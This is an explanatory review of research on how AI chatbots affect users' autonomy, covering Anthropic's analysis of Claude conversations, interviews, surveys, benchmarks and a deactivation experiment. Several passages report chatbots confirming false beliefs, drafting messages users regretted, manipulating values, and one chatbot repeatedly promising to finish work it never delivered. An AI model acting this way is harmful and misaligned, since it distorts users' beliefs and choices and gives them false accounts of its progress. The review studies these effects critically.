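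*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay for an AI to take over tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance and $2 for emotional support. People might offer little because they want to keep a task for themselves, think an AI would do it badly, or don't need help with it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to the amount.

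In Köbis and colleagues' experiments with written instructions, 74 percent of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future. By then they had tried both doing it and delegating it, but stating the preference cost them no money. Bartling and colleagues' method could measure this preference in money if an algorithm replaced the agent. The principal would state how likely the algorithm must be to succeed before she lets it decide, and would later value the two lotteries without knowing where they came from. Running the same game with human agents would show whether people pay more to keep a decision from a machine than from another person.

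## Evidence from everyday use

Nearly all the experiments on advice and delegation lasted a single session and used tasks the researchers chose. Someone who has discussed her work, health and marriage with a chatbot every day for a year may have changed in ways that a single session can't reveal. Researchers have studied habitual use by classifying chatbot conversations, interviewing and surveying users, and paying people to stop using AI.

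### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from Claude's consumer website during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before the environment, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

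A person loses autonomy when her judgements are inauthentic or her actions conflict with her values. Holding a false belief is not in itself a loss of autonomy, because a misinformed person can still choose by her own values.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows more than the patient, and so could override the patient's wishes even if this never happens. There is potential for reality distortion if Claude confirms a delusion, for value judgement distortion if a user asks Claude to decide who is right or wrong, and for action distortion if Claude scripts a user's messages to her partner.

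A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as help with coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For action distortion, a user who asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. Anthropic's summary of the research gives most of these rates:

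| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

At most about 2 percent of conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was 8 percent or more in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent in those about software development. These rates count conversations, not people. If a few users have most of the severe conversations, few people are involved, but each may be in serious trouble.

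### How reliable are the ratings?

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Small errors also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 76 conversations in every 100,000. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 50 of those 76 would be mistakes. The initial filter erred in the other direction by discarding about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They also found that the classifier for "authority projection", meant to find users who submit to the AI, had picked up users who made the AI call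 them "Master".

Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the paper's four authors worked there, and one of them did all the analysis. A Claude model rated conversations that were mostly with another Claude model, so it may have missed faults that the two share. Anthropic did publish unflattering results, and other researchers can reuse its classifier instructions, but they can't check the ratings against the original conversations, which are private.

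### What a transcript can't show

Suppose our loan officer pastes the baker's accounts into a chatbot and asks whether to refuse the loan. The chatbot recommends refusal, and she replies, "Thanks, I'll decline it." She might have been undecided, already set on refusing and looking for confirmation, or about to approve the loan. The transcript would be the same in all three cases. More transcripts wouldn't show whether the AI changed officers' decisions, because everyone in them used it. A researcher could find out by randomly giving the AI to some officers and not to others, then comparing their decisions.

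Signs of regret are better evidence of distortion than the mere potential for it. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But a person can also regret a message that expressed exactly what she felt, because the reply hurt. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. That would be right if the classifier produced no false positives, but ambiguous regret and misread conversations could also inflate the rates.

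### The trend and the thumbs

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

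Part of the rise came from more conversations about personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. Better models could also have produced the trend by making fewer simple mistakes. If fewer people complain about broken code, conversations about personal crises make up a larger share of rated conversations, even if they are no more common overall.

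For every kind of potential to reduce autonomy, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations rated moderate or severe. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier counted regret as one of these signs, and people rarely praise a conversation they regret. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

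Users rated whole conversations and never saw how a more careful assistant would have replied, so a high rating doesn't show that they wanted to be disempowered. The ratings suggest that companies can't rely on users' immediate satisfaction to detect disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on answers to 360 artificial prompts. It neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged the disempowering answers.

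### Who leads the conversation?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, is more reassuring. It used a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72 percent of the conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18 percent, the AI worked with little or no human input. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of conversations about tasks without lasting consequences, but in only 13 percent of those about high-stakes tasks.

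Shao and colleagues work at Stanford, but Anthropic supplied the data, ran the classification and gave them only totals for groups of conversations. Their check of the classifier was also weak. For each category, they compared the classifier's labels with their own on ten conversations, and at first the labels agreed 56 percent of the time. They then revised the instructions until the labels matched on all of the sampled conversations, so the final agreement is poor evidence of accuracy on new ones.

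The two analyses rank some topics in opposite ways. Only 5 percent of conversations seeking personal medical guidance were AI-led, far below the average, yet health was among the topics with the most disempowerment potential. A patient who asks twenty follow-up questions is leading the conversation, but she may still come away with a false belief about her illness. By contrast, the AI led 59 percent of conversations about presentation slides, but a person can leave the layout to a machine without giving up any of her values.

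### Users who feel more capable

Beacock and colleagues studied daily life with AI by interviewing 51 users who lived in New York (18), Singapore (19) and Berlin (14). Between April and July 2025, participants first recorded short videos about three good or bad experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices, and many participants showed them recent chats. In each country, four participants also did an interview with a friend or relative, and four did a follow-up interview.

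The researchers define agency as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around oneself, which is much broader than the sense of agency. Participants described gains of five kinds (the names are pseudonyms):

| Dimension | What users felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT identified a part he couldn't name |
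| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar used AI to structure his thoughts on philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela used AI to calm down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy analysed people's personalities to predict how an interview would go |
| Structural | Deal with institutions | Koh learned enough about autism services to question his son's clinicians |

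Structural gains were the least common, and users rarely felt more able to influence the job market, the government or AI itself. Errors did little to discourage people from using AI. Rhonda's chatbot repeatedly promised to finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using AI, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult.

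Many participants had worries as well. Travis was pleased that AI helped him analyse data, but caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Valerie enjoyed the free time AI gave her but didn't want to become too reliant on it. Isaac, who used AI only to look things up, reported no gain and said he had always felt in control of his life.

Beacock and colleagues don't say how many of the 51 participants reported gains, so we can't calculate a rate from "most" and "many". They also had no independent measure of what participants could do. Charmaine attributed her higher pay to AI and Angela credited it with reversing her prediabetes, but either change could have happened without it. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers, although 40 of the participants mainly used ChatGPT, a competitor's product.

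### Do the two studies conflict?

Anthropic's research and the interviews could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because they measured different things. Sharma and colleagues rated the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Beacock and colleagues recorded how capable people felt after months of use. A user can feel more capable because she is, or because a chatbot has persuaded her that she is. If Claude convinced someone that she had a prophetic calling, she might tell an interviewer that she had gained a lot of agency, while the classifier would rate her conversation as severe.

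Vulnerable users were the most affected in both the interviews and the Claude conversations. In the interviews, people with unstable lives and little support used AI for the most sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. One interviewee, Angela, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and said it had helped her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude conversations, disempowerment potential rose with the user's vulnerability, but a single model rated both from the same transcript, which may have strengthened the link.

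If Angela's conversations had been in Anthropic's sample, the classifier might well have flagged them, but her account doesn't show whether the flag would have been correct. She may have wanted to leave her partner for years and lacked the confidence, or the chatbot may have persuaded her to leave. To find out, a researcher would have to know what she wanted before the conversations and ask her again a year later.

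The two studies would conflict if they measured the same thing in the same people and got different answers. Researchers could ask one group of users how capable they feel, test what they can do without AI, and, with their permission, have independent judges read their conversations. Nobody has yet combined these measures.

### Who stays in the sample

People who get nothing from a chatbot tend to stop using it, so interviews with daily users miss them. Suppose 1,000 people try one, and half feel more capable while the other half feel less capable by the same amount, so the average effect is zero. If 80 percent of the first group but only 20 percent of the second become daily users, 400 of the 500 daily users will report feeling more capable.

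*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots. A study that recruited only current users at that point would have missed these 108 people, and nobody knows how many of the 743 who didn't answer had also quit.

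Selection can also make AI look worse than it is. If people turn to chatbots during a divorce or an illness, regular users may feel less in control of their lives than other people, even if the chatbot helps. In a comparison of users and non-users, the AI would then appear to cause problems that began before people used it.

Conversation logs also have selection problems. Someone who had 50 conversations with Claude during the week of Anthropic's study was about 50 times as likely to contribute a given sampled conversation as someone who had one, so heavy users have a disproportionate effect on the rates. Researchers outside AI companies often rely on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that WildChat may overrepresent certain users and purposes, and that labels assigned by a language model add uncertainty.

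### Critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked each person for three examples of such use and analyzed 936 of them. Participants answered yes or no when asked if they had thought critically in each example. They also rated whether six mental activities, such as breaking down a problem or judging the quality of an answer, had taken more or less effort than without AI.

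Participants said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the examples, and they generally reported less effort with AI. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. Their descriptions suggest that the work shifts from producing material to checking it. For example, a teacher who asked AI for a picture about hand washing noticed that it showed no soap dispensers and changed her instructions.

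The survey can't show that AI erodes critical thinking, though it is often read that way. It didn't follow people over time and had no comparison group, so we don't know how often they would have reported critical thinking on similar tasks without AI. The correlation between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since people trust AI more with easy tasks, which need less thought. The statistical model controlled for the type of task but not its difficulty.

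Less effort isn't necessarily a loss either, since the AI may only have taken over the routine part of a task. Participants also had to compare each task with an imagined version done without AI, which makes their self-ratings even less reliable than usual. Lee and colleagues showed them examples of critical thinking beforehand, so some may have recognised it in their own work more often than they would have without the examples. Experiments that took an AI away after ten minutes are better evidence that using AI worsens unaided performance, though only over a short time.

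### Testing the assistant instead of the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models with 3,000 messages from simulated users. Another language model scored the responses on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. In one test, a simulated statistics student asks for guidance without a direct explanation. A model that asked her questions and suggested an experiment scored 10 out of 10, while one that explained the answer scored 0.

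The test involved no real students. Its scores describe how an assistant behaves and don't measure whether that behaviour protects anyone's agency. An experienced user, for example, may know that her question is vague and prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. A single total would also hide differences between categories. Anthropic's models, for example, scored highest overall but lowest on not manipulating values.

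### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of habitual AI use among 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

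Random assignment sets this study apart from studies such as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which ten South Korean workers kept a diary during four days without language models. A diary can show when during the day people miss the AI. But without a comparison group, a change in how they feel could also come from a stressful week or from writing five entries a day.

Zhao and colleagues did measure autonomy, but as a general psychological need: whether people feel free to live by their own choices. They didn't ask about control over particular decisions or responsibility for them. The differences between the groups, in standard deviations, were:

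| Outcome | By the end of the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower (p = .028) | 0.16 lower (p = .016) |
| Autonomy | No significant difference | 0.18 higher (p = .025) |
| Competence | No significant difference | 0.18 higher (p = .004) |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = .294) |
| General well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference (p = .320) |
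| Time spent working | No significant difference (p = .576) | Not reported |

The autonomy result is marginal, because its p-value rises to .050, exactly at the significance threshold, after correction for the number of tests. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, so the true effect could be negligible or moderate. Oddly, the difference appeared only after people were free to use AI again. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. Alternatively, people may have felt more competent and autonomous because they had managed to give something up for two weeks, in which case giving up television might have had the same effect.

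Uneven dropout makes the result even less certain. Among people who had given up AI for two weeks, 86 percent completed the final survey of that period, compared with 74 percent of the others. The first group had more reason to stay because they could earn an extra $80, while the others could earn less than $6 extra. About a fifth of the two-week group who completed that survey had broken the rules at least once, which would tend to make the measured effects smaller. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid part of the participants' compensation, but the researchers had chosen ChatGPT before receiving the money and report that the company had no say in the study.

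The experiment is also the closest thing to a test of what the daily users told Beacock and colleagues. If AI made people feel much more capable, two weeks without it should have made them feel less capable, but there was no significant sign of this. However, Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Angela, who relied on a chatbot as her advisor and big sister, might well have refused. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but they may still not represent everyone who uses AI.

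The same method could answer questions about decisions if researchers measured them. A bank could hide the AI's recommendations from a random half of its officers for two weeks, then compare how much control the officers reported, how often they refused loans and how well they could explain their refusals. It would also have to record whom the officers asked for help, because those without the AI may turn to colleagues. Some of the people who gave up ChatGPT asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. If the officers did the same, the bank would be comparing AI advice with human advice.
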